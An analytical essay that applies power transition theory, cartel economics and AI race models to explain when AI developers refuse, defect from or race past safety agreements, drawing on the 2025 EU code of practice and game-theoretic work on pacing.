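# What would make an AI developer dissatisfied with the status quo, and what it would then do

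## What it means for a state or an AI developer to be dissatisfied

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, saying the code went far beyond the law it was based on. Mistral AI, a French developer, asked the EU to suspend that law for two years, but signed the code within a month.

The EU's AI Act binds every developer that sells in Europe, but the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta did not sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainties, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Mistral also had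 a complaint about the EU's rules, but it was on the first list of signatories, which Kroet (2025) put at some 26 companies.

Political scientists have worked for decades on a similar question about states: why do some rising powers attack the existing international order while others live with it? In one well-known explanation, the answer depends on whether the rising power is dissatisfied.

### Power transition theory

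Power transition theory tries to explain why the most powerful states go to war with one another. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, and *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1981) later compared it with two older theories. Supporters of the balance of power think that rough equality keeps the peace, and that a state attacks once it is much stronger than its rivals. Supporters of collective security favor a very unequal distribution of power, with all other states united against any aggressor. Both groups assume that states change the distribution of power mainly by gaining and losing allies. Organski and Kugler instead emphasize domestic growth in population, economic productivity, and the government's ability to draw on both.

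They picture the world as a pyramid, with one dominant nation at the top (the United States when they wrote, England before it) and the other great powers just below. The dominant nation benefits most from the international order. Some of the great powers reached full strength only after that order was in place and its benefits were "already allocated", and the dominant nation and its supporters seldom grant these latecomers more than a small share of those benefits. War is most likely when a latecomer becomes as powerful as the dominant nation, or nearly so, and still wants a better place than the order gives it.

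Neither near parity nor dissatisfaction is enough on its own to lead a state to war. A state far down the pyramid may loathe the order but tolerates it, because it would lose a war against the order's defenders. A state that has caught up and likes the order has no reason to fight a war to overturn it. A dissatisfied challenger near parity has both a reason to fight and a real chance of winning, so on this account it is the likely attacker, even though it is usually still weaker than the dominant state.

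In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) found little historical support for any of the theory's main empirical implications. They argue that power transitions are remarkably rare, and that no state has managed for any extended period to arrange the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers. If they are right, this is a serious objection to the theory as an account of past wars. It is a weaker objection to the theory's more modest idea that an actor's behaviour depends both on what it could gain by upsetting an arrangement and on what it already gets.

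### Dissatisfaction as a comparison

Dissatisfaction is much the harder of the two conditions to measure. Economists can measure a country's output, but nobody has an obvious way to measure how much a government minds its place in the world. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) compares two payoffs instead of trying to measure feelings.

In his model two states divide a territory. The first holds a share q and the second holds the rest, 1 − q. If they fight, the first state wins everything with probability p, which stands for its power, and otherwise loses everything. Fighting costs it c whichever way the war goes. Set the value of the whole territory at 1 and of no territory at 0, and the first state can expect p − c from a war. From leaving things alone it gets U(q), the value it places on its present share. The state is dissatisfied if

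p − c > U(q)

and satisfied if it prefers the status quo. (In the full model each side of the comparison is a stream of payoffs over time. Both streams carry the same discount rate, which cancels.)

A state that holds a third of the territory and values land in proportion to its area gets 0.33 from peace. If its chance of winning a war is 0.4 and it would lose 0.1 from fighting, war is worth 0.3 to it, so it is satisfied. If its chance of winning rises to 0.6, war is worth 0.5 and the state becomes dissatisfied. Its land and temperament are the same, but its power has grown while its share of the territory hasn't. Its rival can't be dissatisfied at the same time if the two agree on the odds and neither is risk-seeking, because both would prefer war only if the amounts they expected from it, after subtracting the losses from fighting, added up to more than the whole territory.

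In Powell's model, even a dissatisfied state never goes to war if both states have full information, including each other's costs of fighting. This holds however uneven the distribution of power is. The satisfied state offers the challenger exactly what it expects to gain from a war, which in the example is half the territory. The satisfied state keeps the other half, which is more than it would expect from a war it has a 0.4 chance of winning, once the costs of fighting are included.

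War becomes possible when the satisfied state doesn't know how costly the other would find it. A generous offer avoids war but may concede more than necessary, while a smaller one concedes less if the other side accepts it but is disastrous if the other side attacks. The satisfied state often does best to run some risk. In one case Powell considers, each state knows only that the other's cost lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If g is the gap between power and share, |p − q|, the probability of war is g − g² until the gap reaches one half, and stays at one quarter after that. A gap of 0.1 gives a probability of 9 per cent, and a gap of 0.3 gives 21 per cent. The maximum of one quarter depends on the costs that Powell assumed. The result that the probability is zero when power matches share is much more general, and holds for any two states that don't enjoy risk.

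Powell disagrees with Organski and Kugler, who expect the danger to rise as the two sides approach parity. In his model, parity has no special importance because a state's strength matters only in relation to what it already has. Two equal states with equal shares have nothing to fight over, while a state with two thirds of the power and one third of the territory is a threat to the peace.

### From states to developers

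Powell writes about war, but he notes that other scholars have suggested that international regimes in which force plays no part are also more likely to break down when their members' power no longer matches the benefits they receive. A safety agreement among AI developers could break down in the same way. A safety agreement here means any shared commitment that limits how developers train, test or release models, whether voluntary, like the EU code, or legally binding.

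AI developers fall roughly into two groups. Frontier developers train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. New entrants are trying to catch up with less money, a smaller market share or less compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models).

Rule-makers also use compute to decide which models a rule covers. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can estimate this amount before training, when nobody can yet test the model's capability. A threshold may trigger a duty to report or to test, or a licensing regime in which the developer needs approval from a regulator or an authorised tester before it trains or releases the model.

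Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. These developers cannot recall a model after release, so it is harder for them to obey a rule that requires companies to monitor their users or withdraw a dangerous model than it is for developers that keep their models on their own servers.

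The status quo is the existing distribution of chips, customers and influence among developers, with the laws and agreements that govern them. It plays the part of q. A developer might object to its share on four grounds:

- exclusion from compute: it cannot get the chips it wants, because a government forbids the sale or the supply has gone elsewhere;
- restrictive regulation: a law or code costs it time, money or secrets, or rules out its way of releasing models;
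- licences that favour incumbents: the leaders can easily meet the conditions for approval, and a new entrant cannot;
- lost market access: a government or a major customer shuts it out of business that it had or expected to have.

A developer with a grievance of this kind is dissatisfied only if it expects to do better by changing or leaving the arrangement than by living under it, even after accounting for the downsides of trying. If it then acts on that expectation, lawfully or not, it is a revisionist developer, similar to the states that international relations scholars call revisionist.

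Powell's dissatisfied state has one drastic option, whereas a dissatisfied developer has at least four. It can bargain by lobbying, going to court or applying public pressure. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) reports that Mistral joined more than 45 organisations, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, in a letter asking the president of the European Commission for a delay. A developer can also refuse to join a safety agreement, or join only part of it. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it must now show by other means that it obeys the law in those two areas. A third option is to defect by breaking an agreement it has joined. Finally, it can race harder by speeding up development or spending less on safety, which need not break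 any agreement and is possible even where none exists.

A developer can combine these options by bargaining from inside an agreement. Google did this when it signed the code while its parent company's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the code and the Act risked slowing down AI in Europe (Kroet, 2025, *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*).

Refusal, defection and racing are distinct choices, and they differ in how visible they are. A refusal is public, a company that defects will hide it if it can, and racing harder may be visible only in budgets and testing schedules that outsiders never see. A developer loses almost nothing by sending a letter to Brussels, so even a slight grievance can justify one, whereas breaking an agreement may bring fines and drive customers away. Each option therefore has its own version of Powell's inequality, with its own expected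 gain and its own c, and a developer can be dissatisfied enough to write letters without being nearly dissatisfied enough to cheat.

Powell's model is another reason to discount complaints. In it, a dissatisfied state either accepts an offer or attacks, and never rejects an offer to bargain for a better one. A state that did bargain would reveal that it would not fight, and the other side would then concede nothing more. This applies only partly to AI developers, since companies can win concessions by lobbying alone. But a developer that complains for years and keeps signing agreements gives its regulator some evidence that its alternatives are worse.

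### Where the comparison is weak

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, applies power transition theory to the rivalry between the United States and China. It treats AI as a technology that affects the demographic, economic and political capacities that produce national power. Applying the theory to companies instead of states is a larger inference, and it is weak in several places.

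AI developers are subject to governments that can make refusal more or less damaging to them, whereas Powell's two states have no authority above them. Meta refused to sign the code of practice but is still bound by the AI Act because, as Kroet pointed out, the law applies to developers whether or not they sign. Meta did give up an easier way to comply, since Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and a developer with that kind of government support may have less to lose by refusing than one without it.

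Companies also have owners, so a frontier developer can buy a troublesome new entrant and end the grievance, which great powers can hardly do to one another. Investors can replace a chief executive or withhold the next round of funding, and they may want different things from the managers. Powell treats each state as a single actor with a single set of payoffs, which is a bigger simplification than it looks when applied to a company that depends on outside capital.

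Probably the most important difference is that developers compete under any arrangement and choose how hard to race, whereas states choose between war and peace. In Powell's model, war destroys things that both states value, so they can always find a division that both prefer to fighting. A developer that cuts its safety work may save money while most of the added risk falls on the public. If so, two racing developers could both be content to carry on, and the argument that they ought to be able to strike a deal is much weaker.

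Even where a deal would help, it is unclear who could offer it. Powell's satisfied state can offer its own territory. The leading developers do not make export rules or grant licences, and the officials who do cannot hand over the leaders' customers. Competition law also generally forbids rivals from dividing a market between themselves the way Powell's states divide territory.

Powell acknowledges three limits of his model that matter for AI. It assumes that there are only two states, that their relative power is fixed, and that a settlement does not change that power. AI has many developers, and their ranking changes quickly. Compute is also both a benefit and a source of power, so a developer that wins more chips in a settlement can train stronger models and may soon have grounds to ask for more.

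### Grievance before conduct

Explaining a developer's refusal by its dissatisfaction is circular if the refusal is the only evidence that it was dissatisfied. Any company can also announce a grievance on the day it acts, whatever its real motive. A grievance should therefore count as a possible explanation only if someone documented it before the conduct it would explain, and should otherwise be treated as a justification.

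Mistral's grievance passes this test because its letter was public by 3 July 2025, a week before the Commission published the code and four weeks before the first list of signatories came out. Mistral then signed the code, which a simple theory of dissatisfaction would not predict. Meta's announcement of 18 July does not pass on its own, because Kaplan gave the refusal and the reasons for it together. Meta would pass only if there were also an earlier complaint from the company.

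The test excludes grievances that companies keep to themselves, and it does not correct for exaggeration, which anyone bargaining with a regulator is prone to. Passing it also proves little when the complaint is common. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the general message from European industry was that the Act and its code go too far. A grievance that so many companies share cannot explain why one of them refused to sign and another signed, unless the first had more to gain or less to lose by refusing.

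## The view that excluded developers have reason to break safety agreements

Suppose all the companies building advanced AI agreed to slow down together so that safety work could catch up, which supporters call pacing. Every developer would give up some growth, but the leaders would keep their lead, their customers and their influence over the next set of rules. A new entrant would also give up its chance of catching up for as long as the agreement lasted, so its sacrifice would help secure the leaders' position. If the agreement collapsed, a leader could lose that valuable position, while an entrant would lose much less and might even gain. On this view, the entrant therefore has the least reason to keep its promises.

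The grievance in this argument comes from critics of AI regulation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in September 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is already winning the race, and that Amodei wants governments to require the tests and audits Anthropic already carries out. But Karpf mainly criticizes self-regulation, and he expects the leader to be the one that revises its commitments when they become inconvenient.

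The prediction that disadvantaged developers will cheat comes from conflict theory and, more precisely, from the economics of cartels. In conflict theory, Organski and Kugler expect conflict from latecomers with a small share of the benefits, and Powell expects it from any state whose power exceeds its share. Like a safety agreement, a cartel is an agreement that no court will enforce, and each member can gain for a while by breaking it.

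### Joining an agreement and keeping it

A developer faces two decisions, and cartel theory has a condition for each. It joins if

A ≥ O

where A is its payoff per period inside the agreement and O is its payoff per period outside. Once inside, it keeps the agreement if

A/(1 − d) ≥ D + dP/(1 − d)

The weight d, between 0 and 1, is how much the developer values next period's payoff compared with this period's. The left side is the value of complying forever, A + dA + d²A and so on. On the right, D is what the developer earns in the one period when it cheats before the others react, and P is what it earns in each period after the agreement breaks down.

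*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives conditions like the second one for firms that keep prices high without an explicit deal. In the simplest case, two identical firms split the profit equally. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole profit once, and then a price war leaves both with nothing. Each firm complies if d is at least one half. If the market is split unequally, a firm with share s complies only if d is at least 1 − s. A firm with a fifth of the market therefore needs a d of 0.8, while its rival needs only 0.2, because the small firm has more of the market to capture by cheating and a smaller stream of profit to lose afterwards. This is the most direct formal support for the idea that those at the bottom will cheat first.

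The following example uses invented numbers, with d = 0.9 throughout.

| Invented case | A | D | P | Value of complying | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 10 | 14 | 6 | 100 | 68 |
| Entrant | 4 | 9 | 5 | 40 | 54 |
| Entrant on better terms | 6 | 9 | 5 | 60 | 54 |
| Entrant facing a harsher penalty | 4 | 9 | 3 | 40 | 36 |

The incumbent complies, but the entrant cheats, and more patience wouldn't change that because the entrant earns 4 a period under the agreement and 5 after it collapses. Compliance requires d to be at least (D − A)/(D − P), which is 0.5 for the incumbent and 1.25 for the entrant, and d can't exceed 1. Better terms lower the entrant's threshold to 0.75 and the harsher penalty lowers it to 0.83, so in theory either change is enough to make the entrant comply.

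### What better terms and harsher penalties require

The entrant's extra 2 per period has to come from another developer. If the incumbent gives it up, its A falls to 8, and it still complies because complying is worth 80 and breaking the agreement is worth 68. The deal is possible because the incumbent needs only 6.8 per period to keep complying and the entrant needs 5.4, a total of 12.2 out of the 14 they have between them. With three such entrants, the four developers would need 23 and have only 22, so no division would keep them all in the agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same problem in cartels, where each additional firm leaves every member with a smaller share to protect. *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* notes that attempts to form cartels among firms of different sizes have generally struggled, for example when they tied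 output to size.

According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation deters cheating only if it costs the cheating firm enough and is still in the other firms' interest once the cheating has happened. The easiest retaliation is to abandon the agreement, but this entrant would welcome that. A lower P would probably have to come from outside, through a government fine or a supplier that stops selling chips to developers that cheat.

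Penalties also don't make membership more attractive. Suppose the entrant could earn 5 a period outside the agreement, which is worth 50 in total. With the original penalty, its best plan is to join and cheat, which is worth 54. With the harsher penalty, it does better to stay out, since joining is worth at most 40. It joins and complies only with the better terms, which are worth 60. A regulator that relies on penalties alone may therefore find that developers refuse to join instead of joining and cheating. That could still be an improvement, because the other developers can see a refusal and respond to it.

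### What the four grievances change

If a government takes 1 per period from a developer whatever the developer does, A, O, D and P all fall by 1. Both sides of the joining condition then fall by 1 and both sides of the compliance condition fall by 10, so the developer has no new reason to refuse the agreement or cheat on it, even if it is furious. A grievance affects these decisions only when it reduces some of the four payoffs more than others.

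Exclusion from compute can give a developer either more or less reason to break a safety agreement. If an export ban applies whatever the developer signs, its A falls because it has weaker models to sell. Its D probably falls too, since a developer can't break a limit on large training runs without the chips to do one. But nobody can threaten to withhold chips that the developer already can't get, so P isn't lowered by such a threat. If a government instead supplies chips only to developers that join and comply, exclusion lowers O and P, and the developer has a good reason to stay in.

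Restrictive regulation lowers A when the costs of testing and disclosure come from the agreement itself. A developer that cheats avoids some of those costs, so D falls by less, if at all. The effect on O depends on whether developers outside the agreement must follow the same rules. The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a developer signs the code of practice, so its costs lower both A and O and are a poor explanation for refusing to sign. Extra duties that appear only in the code lower A alone.

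Licences that favour incumbents raise the leaders' A and lower the entrants', though critics and supporters of licensing dispute how often this happens. If a developer can't sell without a licence, its O is also low, and it may accept poor terms because the alternative is worse. Once it has a licence, the fear of losing it lowers its P, but a developer that never got one has no such fear.

A government lowers O by closing its market to developers that refuse to join an agreement, and lowers P by closing it to those that cheat. Both make the agreement more stable. But if a developer has already lost the market for an unrelated reason, membership is worth less to it and the threat of closure doesn't deter it. Lost sales can therefore make a developer more or less likely to comply, depending on whether it could have kept them by complying.

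### The maverick firm

Antitrust economists have long been concerned with mavericks, firms that gain more than their rivals from breaking with industry coordination. They usually want to protect mavericks, whose price cuts benefit customers. Baker (2002), in *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, proposed building the legal analysis of coordination around the maverick. He argued that when an industry coordinates only partly, the maverick constrains prices, so a merger that removes it may let the other firms raise them. The US Justice Department opposed AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile partly for this reason.

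*Endogenous Maverick Behavior* (Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel, 2020) summarises Baker's three ways to find a maverick. An investigator can look for the firm that starts price cuts or refuses to follow increases, compare how much the market reacts when outside shocks hit different firms, or look for underlying traits such as unusually low costs, spare capacity, an ability to expand output secretly and a stronger preference for money now over money later. None of these traits involves a complaint about unfair treatment. Southwest Airlines, a standard example of a maverick, had especially low costs and a different business model.

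The preference for money now is probably the trait most relevant to a new entrant in AI. In one of Ivaldi and colleagues' models, an outside innovator may wipe out the existing firms in any period, so each firm discounts the future more heavily. A 20 per cent chance of this lowers d from 0.9 to 0.72. In the invented example, the incumbent would still comply at that value, but neither the better terms nor the harsher penalty would be enough to make the entrant comply. A developer that might run out of money before the next funding round is in much the same position. Even without a grievance, it could have reason to cheat because it may not survive long enough to be punished.

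The other firms can sometimes get an impatient firm to comply by leaving it a larger share of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example with two patient firms and one impatient one. If the patient firms have a d of 0.9, each will comply for as little as 10 per cent of the market. That leaves up to 80 per cent for the impatient firm, which would be enough even if its d were only 0.2. It is hard to imagine the leading AI developers offering such terms to a struggling competitor.

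Kwoka and colleagues model why a firm becomes a maverick. A small, low-cost entrant faces a large incumbent and can either sell everything it is able to produce at the price the incumbent sets, or coordinate with the incumbent to maximise their joint profit. While the entrant is small, its sales barely affect the price, so it earns more alone. As it grows, its output pushes the price down, and eventually it earns more by cooperating. If the model applies to AI, an entrant's refusal to cooperate may be temporary, and more compute could make it more cooperative. In Powell's model, a rising state becomes more dangerous as it grows, but only because its share of the benefits is held fixed, whereas the entrant's share of the market rises with its capacity.

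Not everyone finds the maverick concept useful. Truth on the Market (2019), a blog on competition law, called it the weakest reason to block a merger and argued for dropping it. Kwoka and colleagues concede that every industry has a firm with the lowest costs, yet many have no recognised maverick. They cite a review of 274 EU merger investigations since 2000, of which only 22 mentioned one. *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review* describes the concept as widely used but rarely defined rigorously. Its own analysis starts from whether each firm in a group would find it worthwhile to take part in dividing up a market. That test is close to the joining condition above, and it gives a safer way to apply the idea to AI, which is to ask what a developer would gain by staying out rather than whether it has a reputation for being difficult.

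### Small firms often stay out, and large ones also cheat

The record of real cartels is more about firms refusing to join than about members defecting. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) cites a study of 54 well-known international cartels, 53 of which left out at least some producers. The Swedish company Powerpipe declined to join the Danish cartel in heating pipes. Chinese producers were outside the vitamin B1 cartel, and as they expanded over three years, the cartel's share of the world market fell from 70 to 52 per cent.

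In Bos and Harrington's model, a sufficiently small firm never joins a stable cartel. It would have to cut its output, which would barely raise the price. It does better outside, where it can charge slightly less than the cartel and sell all it can make, so it benefits from the cartel and has no complaint against it. A small AI developer could be in the same position if the leading developers agreed to slow down. Slowing down itself would reduce the total danger very little, and the leaders' restraint would give it time to catch up. It might therefore refuse to sign the agreement but still hope that it lasts.

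Cartel theory is also divided on which member has the strongest incentive to cheat. Bos and Harrington describe two earlier models. In Compte, Jenny and Rey's model, firms with limited capacity compete on price, and the largest firm has the strongest incentive to cheat if it is big enough. In Vasconcelos's model, firms choose how much to produce, and more capital means lower costs. The smallest firm then has the strongest incentive to break the agreement, although the largest has the strongest incentive to avoid taking part in the punishment. In Bos and Harrington's own model, where members share sales in proportion to capacity, every member has the same compliance condition.

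Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into the simple result about market shares, because shares usually reflect deeper differences in cost or quality. Suppose two firms split sales equally at a price of 10, and one has a unit cost of 4 while the other's is 5.5. The high-cost firm complies if d is at least 0.5, but the low-cost firm needs 0.67 because it earns more on each customer it takes and can still profit in a price war by charging just under 5.5. A firm with a better product has the same advantages. So does a frontier developer, which can win many customers quickly with a stronger model and has little to fear from weaker rivals.

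Secrecy adds to the leaders' temptation to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their internal capabilities until release, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the invented example, the incumbent would also do better to cheat if it could earn 14 a period for seven periods before anyone noticed. Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research and development very unlikely, since firms can't easily monitor one another's research and the results are uncertain and slow to arrive. A safety agreement that limits training faces the same difficulties with every member, including those happy with their position.

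### Whether resentment matters

Neither condition includes how a developer feels. Two entrants with the same four payoffs and the same d will make the same choice, even if one of them thinks the agreement is an outrage. Resentment can still matter indirectly, since angry engineers might leave, which would lower A, or investors might pay for a campaign of defiance, which would raise O. The explanation then depends on what the engineers or investors do, and an observer can look for evidence of that.

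The exception is a developer that values its rank for its own sake. Suppose the entrant on better terms, which earns 6 a period and complies, resents an agreement that marks it as second-class. If that resentment costs it the equivalent of 1 a period and would end when the agreement collapsed, complying is worth only 50, against 53 for cheating, because the developer still bears the cost in the period when it cheats. If it would feel just as slighted after the collapse, the cost applies whether it complies or cheats and doesn't affect its choice. Cartel theory offers no way to estimate this cost, and anyone can invent a figure after the fact to explain a defection. A developer that turned down terms because they left it below its rivals, even though they clearly covered its commercial losses, would be more convincing evidence.

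## The view that falling behind matters more than having a grievance

A new entrant with no complaint about its treatment would still want to catch up, because it would earn more with a better model and it loses customers for as long as its rivals have better ones. On this view, how fast a developer works depends on its place in the race and very little on its opinion of the rules.

This explanation and the grievance explanation lead to different predictions about what a follower will do if it gets the larger share of chips it asked for. A developer that is racing because it resents its small share should then race less, while one that is racing because it is behind will use the extra chips to go faster.

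Most of the support for this view comes from game theory. There is also some experimental evidence, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), though its finding on race position came from exploratory analysis.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by cutting precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. The number e, called enmity, measures how much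 a team minds losing.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the second team has no reason to challenge as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is higher. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20 per cent risk. The leader reduces safety because a rival is close behind, and no team in the model has been treated unfairly.

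The number of teams matters too, and so does what they know. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot in deciding who wins. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. Knowing about capability also adds danger, and the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

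Enmity (e) matters in this model as well as position, because with e = 0 every team chooses total safety however close the race is. Enmity could mean hatred of a rival, but it could equally be commercial, since 1 − e is what a loser still gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a commitment by developers to share extremely large profits. If the losers expected some of that money, e would be lower and every developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety. A developer's expectations about its share therefore matter, but the relevant share is what it gets after losing the race, and this affects a frontier developer that fears losing just as much as an entrant.

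### Two firms and a safety line

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one choice and never reacts to the others, whereas Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety line, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

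The risk of disaster depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm's capability is on or below the safety line. Once its capability is above the line, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate that either stays constant or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm i earns

exp(aA_i − bA_j)

at each moment, where A_i is its own capability, A_j is its rival's, and a is greater than b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a firm that advances by 0.1 while its rival stands still earns about 10.5 per cent more, and the rival earns about 5 per cent less. If both advance by 0.1, both earn about 5 per cent more. Development itself costs nothing.

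Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader does whatever is best for it given that the follower is racing. The leader may advance some distance above the safety line and then pause until the line or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the line and move with it at speed g if they are on it. If they are slightly above the line, they pause until it reaches them, but if they are far above it, waiting is not worthwhile and they race.

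### When pacing beats racing

The simplest case has a constant hazard h everywhere above the line. Suppose the firms start level on the line and discount future profits at rate r. If both pace forever, each firm's profits are worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) times what it currently earns per unit of time. If both race forever, profits grow faster but may end at any moment, and they are worth 1/(r − (a − b) + h). Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

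h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the cutoff for h is 0.2. If r is 0.6, pacing is worth 3.33. Racing is worth 2.86 when h is 0.25, so the firms do better to pace. It is worth 5 when h is 0.1, so they do better to race.

At h = 0.1 the firms race even though a disaster is certain to come eventually, after ten units of time on average. (One unit is the time a firm needs to raise its capability by 1 at full speed.) They count only their own lost profits, and the early profits are large enough to make up for the later loss. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

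A higher cutoff lies at (1 − g)a, which is 0.4 in the example. When both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but gains from its rival's slower progress. A firm that slows down alone doesn't get that gain, so it needs a bigger danger to justify slowing. Below 0.2, racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but permanent pacing from a level start isn't. Between 0.2 and 0.4, both are equilibria. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. Above 0.4, pacing is still an equilibrium but universal racing isn't, because a leader would gain by staying on the safety line for a while even against a rival that never slowed.

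The middle range resembles what some executives say about their own position. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

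Both cutoffs depend only on the danger and on the growth in profit from further progress, not on how much a firm earns. A tax that took half of one firm's profit would change none of its choices, like the flat charge in the cartel conditions. A contented follower in the model therefore races just like a discontented one.

### Catching up is different from defecting

The pacing profile requires the follower to go at full speed while the leader holds back. Suppose the leader is on the safety line with a lead of 0.2. It moves at 0.6 and the follower at 1, so the follower draws level after half a unit of time. The leading capability never rises above the line, and the risk stays at zero.

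If the follower then slows to 0.6, it has caught up and joined the leader in pacing. If it continues at full speed, it crosses the line and defects. It behaves the same way in both cases until then, so an observer who sees a new entrant building data centres as fast as it can learns almost nothing about whether it will respect a limit at the frontier.

The leader has to decide whether to wait before it knows if the follower will pace or keep racing once it arrives. At h = 0.25, racing on is worth 2.86 to the leader. Waiting is worth 3.04 if the follower then paces, but only 2.67 if the follower keeps racing and the leader then races too. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the follower benefits from hurrying, since waiting is less attractive to the leader when the follower is slow.

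A leader with a bigger lead has to wait longer, and in the example it is willing to wait only if its lead is less than about 0.35. With a lead of 0.5, waiting is worth 2.71 and the leader keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that widening the lead never makes a racing leader choose to wait. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that a bigger lead made the leader safer, because their leader can give up part of its lead to be safer and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's leader earns money from its lead at every moment, and waiting means giving the lead up. Position matters in both models, but the greater danger is a close follower in Armstrong and colleagues' model and a distant one in Fudenberg and Koh's.

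The distinction between catching up and defecting also affects how an agreement should work. If an agreement limits every developer's speed, catching up violates it, which gives new entrants the reason to cheat described earlier. An agreement could instead limit how far the most capable models may get ahead of safety work, which would let entrants develop at any speed until they reached the frontier. At least in this model, that would remove much of the entrants' case against pacing without adding risk.

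That last condition is demanding. In the model, a single safety line covers both firms, so a follower below it is automatically safe. A real entrant might not have the leader's safety research, or might not bother to use it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that a catastrophe can start at any lab, whatever its relative capability. Under that assumption, a follower adds to the danger from the beginning. How much it adds depends on the danger posed by AI systems slightly behind the best ones, which neither model can determine.

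### Followers that give up and equals that race

The claim that any follower would race holds only if development is free, and real developers pay heavily for chips and staff. Fudenberg and Koh mention that laggards become discouraged in some older models of patent races, and a developer that is far behind may well decide that the money is better spent elsewhere.

The behaviour of states also gives some reason to doubt this view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that fear of being overtaken can drive an arms race, but it also judges that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The American government describes itself as leading and wants to remove regulation to win. If this is right about both countries, the one that claims to be ahead is more eager to race.

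Labs don't need to be behind to race, either. In Gan's model, the labs are identical, and each chooses how much of its compute to devote to making models more capable. A lab that arrives a year before a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to a commercial prize by 2.5. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. With three labs, each devotes 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, each would devote 0.06 per cent, and the probability would be 6 per cent. Gan chose the 50 per cent in advance and took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the levels are illustrative and the comparisons are more useful. With two labs, each would devote only 11 per cent, while with four, each would devote 95 per cent, the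 model's upper limit.

No lab in this race is behind or has a grievance, but each has the chance to get ahead. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. The labs then slow to the pace of the common rule, because none can gain a lead and each one's research affects all of them equally. Real open releases are later and less complete, so some of the incentive to race would return. Still, the result suggests that the view in this section is better put in terms of what a developer could gain by moving up, whatever its current place.

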